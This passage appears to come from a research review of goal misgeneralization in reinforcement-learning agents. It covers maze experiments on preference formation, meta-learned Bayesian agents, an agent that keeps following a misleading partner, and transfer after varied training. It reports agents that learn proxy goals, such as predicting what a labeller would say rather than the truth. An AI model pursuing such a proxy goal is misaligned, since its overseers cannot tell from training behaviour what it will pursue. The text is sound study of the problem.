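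To prove this, take an agent that pursues the second goal optimally everywhere. In training, its behaviour is also optimal for the first goal, so the method has no grounds for rejecting it. In the situation where the goals diverge, it does very badly by the first. (The proof only needs policies that are optimal for the second goal to be optimal for the first as well, which is the same one-way condition that defines a non-distinguishing level.)

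The lemma depends mostly on its assumption of indifference. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and a designer who understood those preferences could perhaps exploit them. The lemma doesn't give a probability that the system learns the wrong goal, but it does show that more reward, more accurate feedback or more training of the same kind need not eventually determine which goal it learns. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if all the labels are right, "predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would say" fit them equally well, but the two goals give different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to spot.

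The lemma also applies to a task family of any size if two goals require the same behaviour in every task. The agent that followed its partner to the coloured spheres had trained on such a family.

### Training on one goal and then another

If the reward doesn't determine an agent's goal, something else must. Brown and Young looked for patterns in what agents end up pursuing, including agents whose goal changed partway through training.

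The agents moved around 8-by-8 mazes, with a new maze in every episode. The goal was an object with one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring), which makes 12 possible goals. Reaching it gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave −0.1. Twelve agents each trained on a different goal for 3 million steps. Copies of each agent then trained for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red or black goals. The second stage left out blue goals because red and blue play symmetrical roles in the images. The main analysis covers the resulting 108 agents, of which 12 are single-stage and 96 are two-stage.

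To measure preferences, the researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either, over 100 episodes. They did this for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which included one colour and two shapes that no agent had trained to reach. In the main analysis, agents had seen only one object at a time during training, so the reward had not trained them to choose between two.

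The choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, so that the probability of choosing object $A$ over object $B$ is

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}}.$$

They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This figure is an average over all 298 agents they trained, including those trained with an unrewarded "distractor" object in the maze. An agent choosing erratically wouldn't be this predictable, so it seems fair to describe most of these agents as having preferences over objects, even though the training reward didn't require any.

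Among the 108 agents, those trained on a second goal kept preferences from the first. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, in addition to crosses. The same pattern held on average across the two-stage agents. The second stage contained no blue diamonds, so pursuing them was never penalised, and the goals "red crosses" and "red crosses or blue diamonds" led to the same behaviour.

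When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more, which interfered with learning the second goal's new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, and valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. If a bell already predicts food, an animal learns little about a light that appears along with the bell. Agents were often much less attracted to crosses when the cross came second rather than first, but only if the two goals shared a feature.

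Most agents ignored most objects, but those trained for longer on more distinct features pursued more of them. Training length and feature variety are partly correlated, because a second goal adds another 3 million training steps.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the sequence of goals alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change those numbers.

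Let $\phi$ be a list that has a 1 for each feature an object possesses and a 0 for the others, and let $w$ be the ten numbers. The value of the object is $v=\phi\cdot Sw$. The matrix $S$ represents how quickly agents learn to value each feature, and how learning about one spills over to another. If the object is the only one in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-v})$. Simulated training adjusts $w$ in small steps to increase

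$$J=p+\tau\,h(p),\qquad h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The first term rewards reaching the goal, and the second rewards some randomness, which keeps the value from growing without limit. The slope of $J$ is zero when $v=1/\tau$, so training raises the value of the current goal to that level and then stops. In a two-stage simulation, the second stage starts with the values from the end of the first.

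A simplified case shows how this produces the effects above. Suppose agents learn all features equally fast with no spillover, all values start at zero, and $1/\tau=2$. Training on a red cross then has to raise the sum of the values of "red" and "cross" to 2, and it splits any shortfall equally between them.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
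| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the third row, the red cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, because it is red. The second stage only has to add 1 more, so "cross" gains half the value it would have gained from scratch. The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. Swapping the order of the goals, as in the last row, swaps the values of the two shapes.

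The full method has 57 adjustable quantities, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured its error by comparing predicted and observed choices, with zero as a perfect match. The error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing that every outcome is equally likely and 0.204 for a version that uses only the last goal. Even fitting separate scores to each agent's observed choices leaves an error of 0.092. The method correctly predicted the favoured object in 79% or 88% of clear cases, depending on how one treats episodes that ended with neither object. When fitted only to single-stage agents, it also predicted the choices of two-stage agents fairly well, which is good evidence that it describes something real about how these preferences form.

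Another version left out the order of the stages and was almost as accurate, with an error of 0.153. So order can change the outcome a lot in particular cases but explains little of the overall variation. This version was fitted only to agents that trained on two goals one after the other, so it provides no evidence about agents that trained on both at once.

### Why shape won in one maze and colour in another

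Brown and Young found that shape generally influenced their agents' choices more than colour did, which they attribute to the agents' convolutional networks, a type that tends to classify images by shape. But Langosco and colleagues' agent also used a convolutional network, and it followed colour rather than shape when it chose the yellow gem over the red line.

The best explanation of the earlier result comes from *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that the original environment shrinks its images before the agent sees them, which made the line invisible about half the time and the gem invisible about 20% of the time. They therefore trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version with small mazes, pure colours and clearly visible shapes. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line.

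When the red line was then replaced with a green one, many agents switched to the line while others stayed with the gem. These agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the particular training levels. A screen makes yellow by combining red and green, and the network receives red, green and blue as three separate images, so an agent can find a yellow line using only the green image or only the red one. If it uses the green image, a green line looks like a yellow one and a red line is hard to see. The agents' apparent preference for colour over shape was largely an arbitrary choice of which image to use.

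The evidence for this is good but incomplete. In mazes with black backgrounds, the strength of an agent's preference for a green line over a red one explained 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. A few agents did seem to follow shape. In another batch of 512 agents trained on a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

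Brown and Young used a different network, drew red and blue in one channel each, and gave every cell of the maze 16 by 16 pixels. The original version of the earlier maze fitted mazes up to 25 cells wide into images 64 pixels wide, so cells in the largest mazes were less than three pixels wide. Any of these differences could favour shape, but resolution can't be the full explanation, because agents usually followed colour in the simplified maze too. The earlier study also tested a single pair of objects, while Brown and Young averaged over many. Their results varied with the goal: the agent trained on a red cross mostly followed shape, and the one trained on a red diamond mostly followed colour. Their finding that shape beats colour is therefore an average over goals and probably shouldn't be read as a general rule about networks.

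The effect of the random seed is a problem for all of these experiments. Brown and Young trained each agent with one seed and argue that many similar training sequences serve much the same purpose as several seeds. That is reasonable for their averages, but their examples of individual agents could well look different after retraining. Langosco and colleagues got consistent behaviour across several seeds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect this was because the background textures were unevenly spread over the three channels, so most agents came to rely on the same channel.

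### From two goals in sequence to a whole family

Of the experiments here, the two-stage ones come closest to testing varied goals, because they change the rewarded object while keeping the world, the network and the type of reward the same. They give some reason to expect that training on varied goals broadens what an agent pursues. They also suggest that the agent will mostly learn what the goals have in common.

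The simplified equations behind the table can be extended to an agent that trains on $n$ red objects at once, each with a different shape. Every object still has to reach a value of 2, but all of them contribute to the value of "red", and only one contributes to the value of each shape. Red therefore gets a value of $2n/(n+1)$, and each shape gets $2/(n+1)$. With 99 objects, red has a value of 1.98 and each shape 0.02, so the agent would pursue nearly anything red. This is only an extrapolation from a model fitted to much simpler training, but it illustrates how a larger family of tasks could strengthen a shared proxy.

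It is hard to conclude more than this, because training on goals in sequence differs from training on a family. In a family, the old tasks keep coming back, so there is no exact equivalent of an early goal that persists without further reward. Order might still matter where there is a curriculum, as there was for the XLand agents. A cleaner test would train agents on a mix of two, four or all twelve goals, with the same total number of steps and several seeds, and then evaluate them on the same 276 pairs.

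A bigger difference is that these agents never had to work out which goal currently applied. The rewarded object stayed the same throughout each stage, even in the runs with distractors. If an agent trained on every combination of colour and shape, the simplified equations would give all the objects the same value, so the agent would not favour any of them. That works when the maze contains only one object. But when there are several and the rewarded one changes from episode to episode, the agent can't identify it from fixed values for colours and shapes. It needs an instruction, or some way of learning from what happens during the episode.

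## How a meta-learned agent works out its goal

When the rewarded object changes from episode to episode and the agent gets no instruction, it has to infer its goal from the results of its actions. Memory-based meta-learning trains networks to do this, and on small problems they use the evidence almost optimally. But training only teaches a network to use evidence in situations where doing so earned reward. An agent can therefore keep pursuing the wrong goal even while it observes the penalties for doing so.

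### Training a network to adapt

The procedure that Ortega and colleagues describe repeats four steps:

1. Draw a task $\theta$ from the family with probability $P(\theta)$ and reset the network's memory. Nothing in the network's input identifies the task.
2. Let the network act for $T$ steps. At each step it receives its previous action, the resulting observation and reward, and its own memory from the step before. It outputs an action and an updated memory.
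3. Do the same for a batch of other tasks.
4. Adjust the weights to increase the total reward, then start again with newly drawn tasks.

The weights change only between batches, while the memory changes at every step. After training, the weights stay fixed, so whatever the agent finds out about its current task has to go into its memory.

The procedure aims to maximize the expected total reward over the whole family:

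$$J(\pi)=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\;\middle|\;\theta,\pi\right].$$

The expectation is the average total reward of policy $\pi$ in task $\theta$, and the outer sum weights each task by how often it comes up. Reward counts from the first step, so exploring gives up some early reward. It raises the total only if the network uses what it learned to earn more later in the episode.

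### Why the best policy acts on Bayesian beliefs

The agent's choices can depend only on the history $h$, meaning its actions, observations and rewards so far. If two tasks have produced the same history, the agent has to respond to both in the same way. Training therefore scores each response by its average result over all the tasks in which that history occurs. Those tasks occur in the proportions

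$$P(\theta\mid h)=\frac{P(\theta)\,P(h\mid\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(\theta')\,P(h\mid\theta')},$$

where $P(h\mid\theta)$ is the probability that task $\theta$ produces these observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. This is Bayes' rule, with the frequency of each task in training as its prior probability. The policy with the highest $J$ acts as if it had updated its beliefs by this rule and then chosen the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody has to program the rule, because the training episodes already contain the tasks in the right proportions.

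A "belief" here is whatever information in the memory does this job, and it can be compact. Ortega and colleagues give the example of predicting the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. After $n_H$ heads and $n_T$ tails, the best estimate of the probability of heads is $(n_H+1)/(n_H+n_T+2)$. The memory only has to store the two counts, so "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" can lead to the same state. When Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on this problem, its memory states formed a grid very similar to the one the theory predicts.

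The argument assumes that training finds the best policy, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. They also point out that if a combination of input and memory never occurred in training, the network's response depends on how it generalizes. The Bayesian account describes the best policy for the training family, so it may not hold for histories that no training task would produce.

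### Two doors and a partner

Suppose one of two doors is right for a whole episode of 20 tries. The right door gives a reward of 1 on 90% of tries, and the wrong door does so on 10%. At the start of the episode, a partner points to a door, and in 99% of training episodes that door is the right one. The agent tries that door and gets no reward.

Failure is nine times as likely at the wrong door as at the right one, so each failure at the partner's door divides the odds that the partner was right by nine. The odds start at 99 to 1 and fall to 11 to 1 after one failure. The corresponding probability falls from 0.99 to about 0.92 after one failure, 0.55 after two and 0.12 after three. A success at one door is as informative as a failure at the other, so the agent learns the same amount whichever door it tries. Its best policy is therefore to try the door that is more likely to be right, which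 means staying with the partner's door through two failures and switching after the third.

Training can teach this because three early failures usually mean the partner is wrong. Suppose the agent begins each of 100,000 training episodes by trying the partner's door three times, and the partner is right in 99,000 episodes and wrong in 1,000. All three tries fail in about 99 of the episodes where the partner is right and about 729 of those where the partner is wrong. The partner is therefore right in only 12% of the 828 episodes that begin with three failures, so a network that switches at this point earns more on average than one that stays.

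The result depends heavily on how reliable the partner was in training:

| Partner right in training | Belief after 1 failure | After 2 | After 3 | Average reward lost by never switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.016 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column compares an agent that always uses the partner's door with one that knows the right door from the start and earns 18 on average. If the partner is right 80% of the time, a single failure is enough reason to switch, but if the partner is always right, no number of failures changes the agent's belief about which door is right. An agent trained with a partner who is always right sees many failures, but all of them are bad luck at the right door. Switching would have reduced its reward, so it has correctly learned to ignore failures.

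The row for 99.9% is perhaps more worrying. The ideal agent would still switch, after four failures. But a network that never switches loses only 0.016 out of about 18, and training may well stop before it corrects such a small error. This is the same problem as with rare distinguishing levels, except that the rare thing is a kind of partner rather than a layout. Two networks could have almost the same training score and behave completely differently with a partner who is usually wrong.

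The training signal also affects how an agent acts on its beliefs. Ortega and colleagues describe another method where an expert for each task supplies the correct action and the network learns to predict it. The network then chooses each option with a probability equal to its belief that the option is correct, which is called Thompson sampling. Such an agent would still choose the partner's door 92% of the time after one failure, and 12% after three. It would sometimes try the other door even while it believed the partner was probably right.

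### How close trained networks come to the ideal

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 small problems with known optimal solutions. In ten of them, a network predicted the next item in a random sequence. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs (a two-armed bandit). Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the researchers trained ten networks for each problem.

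The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. On the prediction problems, Mikulik and colleagues gave both the same observations and compared their predictions at each step. On the bandits, they compared total rewards, because several policies can be optimal there. Networks with different starting weights followed rather different paths early in training but all converged on the optimal behaviour. In the paper's illustrated examples, the networks continued to match the optimal agents for 30 steps, although they had trained on episodes of 20.

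Mikulik and colleagues also tested whether the networks' internal calculations resembled the optimal agent's. They trained one translator to convert the optimal agent's internal states into states of the network's memory, and another to do the reverse. They then checked whether the translated states matched and still led to the right outputs. The translations mostly worked well, but the states of untrained networks often matched about as closely as those of trained ones. The researchers suspect a "reservoir effect", in which even a random network with memory retains much information about its past inputs. The behavioural evidence is therefore more convincing than the evidence from matching states.

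These results show that ordinary training can find the Bayesian solution when the problem is small and the test tasks come from the training family. In one of the bandit problems, each option's chance of giving a reward was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The option that looked better at first must often have been the worse one, so the network got plenty of practice at switching options. An agent would get hardly any practice at changing course if its partner misled it in only one episode in a thousand.

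### The agent that kept following a misleading partner

The sphere-visiting agent that Shah and colleagues tested with an "anti-expert" was a meta-learned agent of this kind. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues trained it for "cultural transmission", where an agent picks up a behaviour from another player and keeps using it after that player has left (*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, 2023).

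Each episode placed coloured spheres at random in a simulated 3D landscape with obstacles and drew a new hidden order for visiting them. The agent got 1 point for entering the next sphere in the order and lost 1 for entering a wrong one. The first sphere it entered always earned a point, and the reverse order was equally good. With five spheres, a random guess at the whole order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

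An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), reports that the network had a memory and that its inputs included its previous reward. The agent's partner was a bot programmed with the correct order. The bot appeared and disappeared during training episodes, so the agent had to remember the route as well as follow it. The network was also trained to predict the bot's position, which encouraged it to attend to the bot. Following the bot earned the agent no reward in itself.

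The agent learned well from a good partner. In 1,000 trials, the bot demonstrated one of the two rewarded directions, and every complete, correct cycle the agent made went in that direction. The agent could also learn a route from a recording of a human player and continue it alone.

Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with different bots for 100 episodes each, in worlds with obstacles and five spheres. The partner now stayed for the whole episode. With the anti-expert, which always went to an incorrect next sphere, the agent did far worse than a random policy. For comparison, the original researchers found that an expert bot averaged 23.5 points in a flat five-sphere world of the same size. An agent that visited spheres at a similar rate but in a wrong order could lose about as many points as the expert gained.

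The earlier version of the paper describes two episodes. In one, the bot followed the correct order for 900 steps and then switched to an incorrect one, and the agent kept following the bot. In the other, the bot showed an incorrect order and then left, and the agent continued on the wrong route by itself.

### What the partner's record in training explains

The partner was almost perfectly reliable in training. Its speed and how often it disappeared varied, but it always headed for a correct sphere. Bhoopchand and colleagues call the agent's response to a wrong demonstration "unsurprising" because the agent had only met near-perfect experts. These training conditions are close to the bottom row of the table, where the partner is always right and failures don't change the agent's belief.

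The comparison isn't exact, because a reliable partner's door in the two-door example still fails 10% of the time, so the agent learns to expect some failures, while following the bot into the next sphere always earned a point in the sphere world. If the agent lost a point in training, it had probably strayed into the wrong sphere or misremembered the route, and if the bot was present, the best response was to follow it again. A run of penalties while following closely would have been practically impossible. Bayes' rule gives no answer if a history has zero probability under every task in the family, so the agent's behaviour then depends on how the network generalizes. Treating the penalties as its own mistakes would fit its training, although the experiments don't show whether the network did this.

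The rewards contained enough information for the agent to correct itself. Five spheres form ten pairs, five of which are neighbours in the rewarded order. The agent loses a point when it moves between the two spheres in any of the other five pairs. An agent penalized on all five wrong pairs could therefore work out the correct order by elimination. Even without working out the order, it could have avoided further losses by staying away from the spheres.

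By Shah and colleagues' definition, goal misgeneralization requires that the agent be capable of the intended goal. This agent couldn't solve the task when the bot was absent from the start, so it may never have learned to discover an order by experiment, and its failures could reflect that missing skill rather than a wrong goal. The episode where the bot changed to a wrong order halfway through is good evidence against this explanation. The agent had been following a correct route, and other episodes showed that it could continue such a route alone, but it followed the bot instead. This is only one episode, but it fits the results with the anti-expert.

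It is harder to say whether the agent had a wrong goal or a wrong belief. An agent that wanted to visit the spheres in the correct order, and was certain its partner knew that order, would behave just like one whose goal was to follow its partner. The behavioural definition of a goal doesn't require choosing between the two. The distinction matters for the remedy only if one could change the belief without changing the goal, and this network would store both in the same weights.

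### A simpler family produced a more independent agent

Bhoopchand and colleagues also trained an agent in a small, empty world with four spheres, where a random guess at the order is right one time in three. The agent first learned to follow the bot, and then to remember the route. Later it learned to test possible orders for itself, and it scored well whether or not the bot was there. It outscored the bot by taking more efficient routes.

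The researchers measured dependence on the bot by how much its presence raised the agent's score. Let $E$ be the bot's score, and let $A_{\text{full}}$, $A_{\text{half}}$ and $A_{\text{solo}}$ be the agent's scores with the bot present throughout, for the first half, or not at all. The measure is

$$\text{CT}=\frac{(A_{\text{full}}+A_{\text{half}})/2-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}.$$

An agent that only follows gets a score of about 0.75, and one that also remembers the route perfectly gets about 1. In the small world, the score rose towards 1 and then fell back towards 0 as the agent became independent.

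The main agent's curriculum made the worlds larger and more difficult whenever the measure rose above a threshold, which kept it between 0.75 and 0.85. When the researchers tried a simpler curriculum that only increased the size of the world, the agent no longer reached the independent stage. This was intentional, because they wanted an agent that learned from others. But it means that a wider range of tasks came with less learning from reward, since in difficult worlds following the bot remained much easier than experimenting.

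Testing the independent agent with an anti-expert would help separate the two explanations of the main agent's failure. If the independent agent also followed the anti-expert, the ability to experiment would not be enough, and the agent would also need experience of partners who are wrong. Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training with a variety of partners, including unreliable ones and ones with different objectives, so that the agent learns when to trust a demonstration. In the two-door example, this amounts to moving from the bottom row of the table to the top one.

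Random errors in a partner's movements may not provide enough variety. The main agent could already learn and remember a route with up to 30% noise in the bot's movements, despite having trained without such noise. A noisy partner is still worth following if it is trying to reach the right sphere, but a partner with a different goal may not be.

### When a family doesn't require inference

Following the bot was a single policy that worked in every training task, although the correct order kept changing. One can measure how much a family rewards inference by comparing the best policy overall with the best policy that ignores the rewards it observes:

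$$\Delta=\max_{\pi}J(\pi)-\max_{\pi\text{ ignoring rewards}}J(\pi).$$

If $\Delta$ is zero, training does not push the network to learn about its goal from reward. In the two-door example, the last column of the table is an upper limit on $\Delta$. With a partner who is right 99% of the time, $\Delta$ is at most 0.16, even if each door is equally likely to be the right one. Without a partner, an agent that ignored its rewards would earn 10 on average in 20 tries, while one that knew the right door would earn 18, so the agent could gain much more from inference.

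A large $\Delta$ doesn't guarantee that training will find the better policy. In the task family Bhoopchand and colleagues used, an agent could score consistently only by inferring the goal from reward. But when they trained their network with memory and no expert, its early exploration mostly led to penalties, and it learned to avoid the spheres altogether. The agents that did learn to experiment had first learned to follow a bot.

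Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, make a related point about task families with varying physics. They measure how much knowing a task's hidden features improves predictions of the next state when the current state and action are already known. They call this improvement "predictive headroom", and it can be small.

The tasks may hardly differ in the situations the agent encounters. In a grid world where each action had some hidden probability of failing, the headroom was only 0.055 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Weighting all positions and actions equally raised it only to 0.062.

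The current state may also reveal the task. In another grid world, a hidden wind pushed the agent around. Knowing the wind would have been worth an average of 0.871 nats across the whole grid if the agent's position gave no clue to it. In the states the agent visited, it was worth only 0.077 nats, mainly because drifting to one side is already evidence of the wind's direction. When the researchers moved the agent to a random position every two steps, the value of knowing the wind rose to 0.723 nats.

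These experiments used random actions and concerned prediction, so they don't directly measure what a trained policy learns about its goal. But the partner in the sphere world had much the same effect as the drift. Its movements revealed the correct order, so the rewards added little information. Randomizing the hidden goal is therefore a poor test of inference from reward if the agent can usually identify the goal from something else it observes.

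A network may learn to infer tasks even when nobody has designed a family of them. Ortega and colleagues show how this can happen when a network with limited memory trains on one long stream of data. The memory keeps returning to the same state, and the stretches in between act like separate episodes with different hidden tasks. They warn that designers can't easily control what such a network learns.

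### Altering the reward that an agent observes

Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, proposed a more direct test of whether an agent takes its goal from the reward it observes. A researcher would train an agent that has a memory and receives its previous reward as an input. After training, the researcher would alter this input so that it no longer matched the original reward, and see whether the agent pursued the altered input or the original reward.

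If the agent kept pursuing the original reward, its goal would appear to be stored in its weights. If it pursued the altered reward and did badly on the original one, it would appear to rely on the signal. An agent that did badly on both might just be confused by an unfamiliar input. Hubinger suggested comparing this agent with one that never observes its reward and one that sees the reward for each available action in advance. Possible variations include adding noise to the signal or replacing it with the output of a random network.

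No published experiment seems to do exactly this. The anti-expert experiment is related, but it kept the reward signal accurate and changed the partner.

The two-door example suggests what the proposed test would find. Suppose the researcher swaps success and failure in the reward signal. The right door then appears to give a reward 10% of the time and the wrong door 90%. An ideal agent trained with a partner who was right 80% or 99% of the time would soon move to the wrong door and mostly stay there. An agent trained with a perfect partner would ignore the signal and continue to earn the true reward. Ignoring the signal leaves this agent vulnerable to a misleading partner, but it would protect the agent when the signal is corrupted. On this account, whether a meta-learned agent relies on observed reward depends on which sources of information were reliable in training, and on how much the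 agent gained by checking one against another.

An agent that followed the signal to the wrong door might still have been trying to find the right one, using the signal as evidence because its training had taught it to. It would behave the same way if the signal itself were its goal, as long as it had no other evidence about which door was right. To distinguish the two goals, the researcher would have to train the agent on a family of tasks in which the signal was sometimes wrong and another cue showed when, and then see whether the agent discounted the signal in those cases.

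## How far training on many tasks carries over to new ones

An agent that infers its goal from evidence may only be able to consider goals it met in training. If a new task has a different goal, the agent could treat it as the most similar training task, or it could work out what the new task requires. On simple prediction problems, networks switch from relying on familiar tasks to working out new ones as the number of training tasks grows. Agents that act also tend to do better on new tasks after more varied training, but most of those agents were told their goal, so the experiments mainly measure skill at pursuing a given goal.

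### From recognizing tasks to learning them

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the pixels in a different way and reassigned the ten labels, so an image of a 3 might be labelled 7 throughout one task and 0 throughout another. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, received a sequence of labelled images and had to label the next one, with its weights fixed during testing.

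With few training tasks, the network memorized them. It labelled images correctly from the start, and further examples made no difference. With more tasks, it improved over a sequence, but only on tasks from its training. It apparently used the examples to recognize the task and then recalled its labels. With at least $2^{13}$ (8,192) tasks, it also improved on new ones.

This general procedure also worked on other kinds of image. A network trained only on digits was given 99 labelled pictures of clothing and then labelled the next one correctly 62% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. With small colour photographs, its accuracy was only 19%.

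The type of network mattered as well as the number of tasks. With the same training, a recurrent network reached 25% on new digit tasks, while the transformer reached 74%. Across several types of network, the amount of memory available during a sequence predicted success better than the number of weights did. Training on a very large number of tasks could also stall for tens of thousands of steps. Using the same labelling in part of every training batch removed the delay, perhaps because it gave the network something easy to memorize first.

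### A threshold between two strategies

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses a setting where the two strategies make different predictions that can be calculated exactly. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. Each example pairs an input $x$, also a list of eight numbers, with an output $y=w\cdot x$ plus noise. A transformer sees up to 16 examples and predicts each output in turn. The researchers trained it on $M$ hidden lists drawn from a normal distribution and tested it on new lists from the same distribution.

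A predictor that assumes every task is one of the $M$ training tasks would estimate $w$ as a weighted average of the lists it knows:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\left(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\right)^2\right).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25 in the main experiments. Lists that fit the examples well get more weight. No method does better than this one on the training tasks. For new tasks from the full distribution, the best method is ridge regression, which calculates $w$ directly from the examples and pulls the estimate slightly towards zero.

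A version with a single number shows how much this matters. Suppose training included only tasks with $w=1$ and $w=-1$, the new task has $w=0.5$, and every example from the new task is $x=1$, $y=0.5$.

| Examples seen | Estimate from recalled tasks | Estimate from ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

The recalling predictor assigns more probability to a wrong answer as evidence accumulates, because its only options are 1 and −1, and 1 fits the evidence better.

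With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the recalling predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Training on more examples of the same tasks made it more like the recalling predictor when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, the extra examples made it more like ridge regression, although recalling would have given a lower training error.

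This result qualifies the Bayesian account of meta-learning, in which an optimally trained network uses the frequencies of its training tasks as prior probabilities. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) found that networks come close to optimal Bayesian prediction even when the statistics of a sequence change without warning. But above the threshold, the regression network made predictions as though any list of eight numbers were a possible task, and it could solve new tasks because it had not fully adapted to its training tasks.

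The threshold depends on the network and the problem. For a smaller transformer, it was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. Training four times as long didn't change it, but a penalty on large weights lowered it. When the hidden list grew from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32, the threshold only doubled each time, from roughly $2^{14}$ to $2^{16}$, although the space of possible lists grows exponentially. This is encouraging for larger problems, but there is no reason to expect the same figures for games or written instructions, where it isn't clear how to count tasks.

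### What the two strategies would mean for a goal

Neither of these networks acted or received rewards, so the results apply to goals only by analogy. Suppose an agent has trained to fetch whichever of fifty household objects currently earns a reward. In a new house, it sees someone earn rewards by fetching lanterns, which were not among the fifty. An agent that recalls tasks might conclude that lamps, one of the original fifty, earn the reward, and each further lantern would make it more certain. It would then fetch lamps competently, an example of goal misgeneralization. An agent that works out its goal from scratch could start fetching lanterns.

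The second agent would be more useful, but what it pursues would depend more on the evidence it happens to get. Its general procedure could also rely on a proxy. For example, the sphere-visiting agent could learn a new route in every episode, but it still followed a partner that led it to the wrong spheres.

Raventós and colleagues could tell the strategies apart because they knew what predictions each would lead to on a new task. A comparable test for an agent would need situations where the nearest trained goal and the new goal require different behaviour, and experiments on transfer seldom include such situations.

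### Early results with agents

Stooke and colleagues' XLand agent was an early sign that training on varied tasks could help agents that act. It trained on about 3.4 million tasks in 4,000 worlds. The researchers then tested it on games and worlds held out of training, and on games they designed by hand, such as hide and seek. It earned at least some reward in all the automatically generated test tasks except a handful that were impossible even for a person.

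Although the agent was told its goal, it could have earned some reward while often pursuing something else. The held-out games also used the same building blocks as the training games, so they tested new combinations of familiar relations.

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), Bauer and colleagues used meta-learning to train the Adaptive Agent in an extended version of XLand, with a pool of some 25 billion tasks. The agent was again told its goal and had several attempts at each task, but it often had to discover hidden rules about how objects combine. On held-out tasks it improved within a few attempts, about as quickly as human players. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to investigate unfamiliar rules, but much weaker evidence about how the agent would choose a goal, because it never had to choose one.

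An earlier result shows that little may carry over from a narrow family of tasks. In *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Objectives*, Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019) tested RL², a memory-based meta-learning method, on simulated control problems. Cheetah is a running robot, Hopper is a one-legged robot, and Lunar is a spacecraft that has to land. The table gives RL²'s average return in each.

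| RL² trained on | Cheetah | Hopper | Lunar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah and Hopper | 5180 | 289 | −479 |
| Lunar and Cheetah | 2218 | 5 | 283 |

After training on Lunar and Cheetah, RL² performed about as well on Lunar as the best standard algorithm in the comparison, which averaged 288. On Hopper, which was not part of its training, RL² scored 5, while the standard algorithm scored 2718 after training on it directly. The researchers concluded that RL² had fitted its learning procedure entirely to the training environments.

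This doesn't contradict the XLand results, because two environments are hardly a broad family. It also isn't clear evidence about goals. RL² had to infer the goal from its rewards, but the experiment measured only return, and a return of 5 could come from an agent that had lost control of the robot.

The paper's own method, MetaGenRL, did much better on Hopper after training on the same two environments, with a return of 2363. It learns a rule for updating networks, then uses that rule to train a new network from scratch in the new environment, which takes up to a million steps of interaction. The new network has no earlier goal to carry over, because it learns what to pursue from the new environment's reward.

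### Three kinds of variety in Banyan

*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces a grid world called Banyan to find out which kind of variety helps. The agent has to make a particular object by transforming things or combining them in pairs. Researchers can vary three aspects of the task separately. The layout is the walls and the starting positions of the objects. The topology is how many steps the recipe has and which of them combine two objects. The object assignment is which particular objects fill each place in the recipe.

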